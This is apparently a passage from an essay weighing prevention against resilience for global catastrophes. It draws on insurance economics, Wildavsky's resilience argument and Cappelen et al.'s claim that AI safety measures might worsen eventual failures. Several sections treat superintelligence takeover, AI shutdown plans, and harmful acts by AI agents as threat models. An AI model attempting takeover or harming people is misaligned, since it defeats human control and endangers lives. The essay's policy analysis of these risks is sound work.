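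Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, because someone whose policy covers the damage has less reason to limit it. But market insurance and self-protection can be complements, a result Courbage (2001) calls surprising in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. For example, a burglar alarm might lower the premium enough to make a larger policy worth buying. Bourgeon and Picard later showed that people may want both market insurance and self-insurance if their own precautions do little to reduce the largest losses and market insurance is expensive.

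No company could insure humanity against extinction. Cook and Graham point out that the theory is also limited because it was developed for goods with a market value, not irreplaceable ones. A household can replace a stolen television but not a dead child. Similarly, a stockpile can compensate a country for a lost harvest, but nothing can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them all.

In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply the distinction to whole countries. They imagine an island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with 6-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with 15-foot dikes. The island can also store goods in dry years for use in a flood.

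Suppose each flood destroys goods worth 66. If the island stockpiles to spread this loss evenly over all its years, it gives up 33 a year without dikes, 11 with the lower dikes and 6 with the higher ones. The lower dikes are therefore worth building if they cost less than 22 a year.

Now suppose that one ministry builds dikes and another manages the stockpile. Once the stockpile fully makes up for a flood, the island is no worse off in a wet year than in a dry one. If the dike ministry ignores the fact that dikes make the stockpile cheaper, it sees no benefit in preventing floods and builds nothing. The island then gives up 33 a year when it could have given up 11 plus the cost of the dikes. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard". Moral hazard usually means taking more risk because somebody else will pay, but here the island itself pays. They conclude that governments tend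 to neglect measures that make war or disaster less likely, and should plan protection and insurance together.

Ihori and McGuire derive this result mathematically and do not test it against real budgets. The result also assumes that the stockpile can replace everything the flood destroys. No refuge could do that after a nuclear war, so even a ministry that ignored its effect on other budgets would have strong reasons to prevent such a war.

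Caution does not always favour prevention either, as Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985. Suppose a family with savings of 100 has a 60 per cent chance of losing 50, and can cut that chance to 40 per cent by spending 10. It would have 70 left on average either way, but spending the 10 would lower its worst outcome from 50 to 40, because the loss could still happen. A family that feared the worst outcome above all would keep the 10. The same reasoning applies to disasters with survivors, who might wish that their government had spent the money on food instead of prevention. It does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the money saved.

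### Taking more risk behind a backup

Sagan's worry that people who feel safer take bigger risks applies to refuges too. In the takeover example, cutting e from 0.9 to 0.85 would lower the risk of extinction only if c stayed below about 10.6 per cent. If confidence in the refuges raised c from 10 per cent to 11, the programme would increase the risk of extinction. A programme that halved e would still reduce that risk unless c doubled. The most dangerous kind of backup is therefore a weak one that people wrongly trust. Even a strong backup could lead to more deaths if it made catastrophes more frequent.

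Safety measures need not make people much more reckless. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving. Their finding is weak evidence about how governments or AI companies would react.

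The effect also depends on whether the people protected are the ones who control the danger. During the Cold War, some critics feared that shelters would make leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. That worry was reasonable for the United States or the Soviet Union, but much less so for Switzerland, which had no nuclear weapons. Similarly, a farmer's grain store is unlikely to change what an AI company does.

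Preparing for an AI shutdown is a harder case, because leaders might approve a more dangerous system if they believed they could always switch it off. To prevent this, regulators could apply the same safety standards they would if no shutdown plan existed.

### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known general case for resilience. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), published shortly after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he defined resilience as "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". This includes emergency response as well as recovery. Its opposite, anticipation, means stopping dangers before they appear.

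Wildavsky argued that people learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. The steam engine would never have passed a test that demanded proof of safety first. Preparing for every conceivable danger would also use up the money and skill that people would need for the dangers that arrived. He advised developing a variety of energy sources, so that others would remain if one failed. But he accepted that relying only on resilience would overwhelm people's ability to respond, and he favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous threats.

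Wildavsky developed this into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the book's rule is to prefer resilience unless people can predict a danger well and also know what to do about it. Large asteroids meet both conditions, because astronomers can calculate their orbits and engineers could try to deflect them. A supervolcano fails at least the second, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption.

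Short objects that some damage may have a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. He adds that the people who suffer from an error are often not those who benefited from the trial, and that monitoring public health, a form of anticipation, has helped people live longer.

The objection about thresholds is decisive for a takeover by a superintelligence. Wildavsky's rule only works if somebody survives the mistake and is free to act on the lesson. That condition matters more here than the disagreement among experts about how likely a takeover is and how to stop it, which would otherwise seem to favour resilience. Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown in small doses, which is impossible with a takeover of the whole world. His argument is much stronger for minor AI accidents, which engineers can study and correct.

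### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some forms of prevention may also do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Refusing would be kinder, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she fell, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

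Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures delay that failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. If all four premises are true, it would be better not to make AI safer. They consider this conclusion highly implausible but find it difficult to say which premise is wrong.

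An optimist would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, while causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes outpace safety, and later lapses would do more harm.

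Another reply is that people could soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but warn that mitigation could postpone the failure or make its timing less predictable. For example, suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 causes damage of 100. If the failure is instead equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage is (25 + 225) / 2 = 125. They concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent a fall and soften it.

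The most convincing reply is to count all the failures instead of only the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If nobody can protect the town or the city, saving the village is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be on the larger town. They answer that losing the village might have led people to protect the town.

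That answer shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a small AI disaster would kill H₁ people and a later one H₂, and that a safety measure would certainly prevent the small disaster and has a chance q of preventing the large one. Without the measure, the small disaster happens and has a chance r of shocking people into preventing the large one. The expected deaths are (1 − q)H₂ with the measure and H₁ + (1 − r)H₂ without it. The measure does harm only if

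r > q + H₁/H₂

If the small disaster would kill 100,000 people and the large one 10 million, and the measure has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the large one, the small disaster would need more than a 31 per cent chance of preventing it to result in fewer expected deaths. Nobody knows whether people would learn enough from a small disaster to make prevention that likely. The harmful acts by AI agents in 2026 did not halt development, though they were far less serious than the disasters in this example.

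A disaster could protect people later only if it led them to adopt safety measures that work or to stop building more powerful systems. If such measures exist, it would be better to adopt them before anyone dies. The argument is therefore most persuasive as a case for limiting how powerful AI becomes, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some research as a possible consequence. A limit would reduce the harm that a failure could do. The taboo on creating mirror bacteria avoids the problem in the same way, because it does not help anyone build a more dangerous organism. Stocks of food and medicine do not make AI more powerful either, so the argument counts against them only if they encourage developers to take more risks.

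### When each should come first

Prevention must come first when a catastrophe would probably leave no survivors, or none who could recover, and nobody knows how to change that. A takeover by a superintelligence is the clearest case, because hiding would probably fail and, even if it succeeded, would not restore human control. The presence of both c and e in the formula does not justify spending equally on them. Money for resilience against such a takeover should go first to research into whether anything could lower e, and to refuges only if that research finds something that could.

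Prevention also deserves priority when a few people control the cause and would lose little by stopping. Mirror bacteria are an example, since hardly anyone wants to make them. The case for putting prevention first is stronger if those people would take more risks once they had a backup.

Resilience should come first when people can't stop the cause, as with a supervolcano, or when other people control it. New Zealand has almost no influence over whether NATO and Russia go to war, but it can decide how much wheat seed and diesel it stores. An AI company, by contrast, can make its own systems safer but is badly placed to feed a country. The right division of money between prevention and resilience may therefore differ between organisations, even if they agree about every probability.

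Unforeseen dangers are another reason for resilience, and they led Jebari to propose a shelter. A general measure can also reduce known risks as much as a specific one. Suppose that each of five risks has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction. A food programme that lowered each by a tenth would reduce the total by 0.05 percentage points, the same as a measure that halved one of them. The food programme might also help against a sixth risk that nobody had thought of.

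Engineered pandemics that spread from person to person fall between these cases. Controls on synthetic DNA can lower c, respirators and closed borders can lower g, and isolated communities already lower e, so a large budget should pay for all three layers. A mixture also makes sense for AI systems too weak to complete a takeover. Developers should still try to prevent attempts, but manual controls and a few months of food could determine whether people outlast the AI systems.
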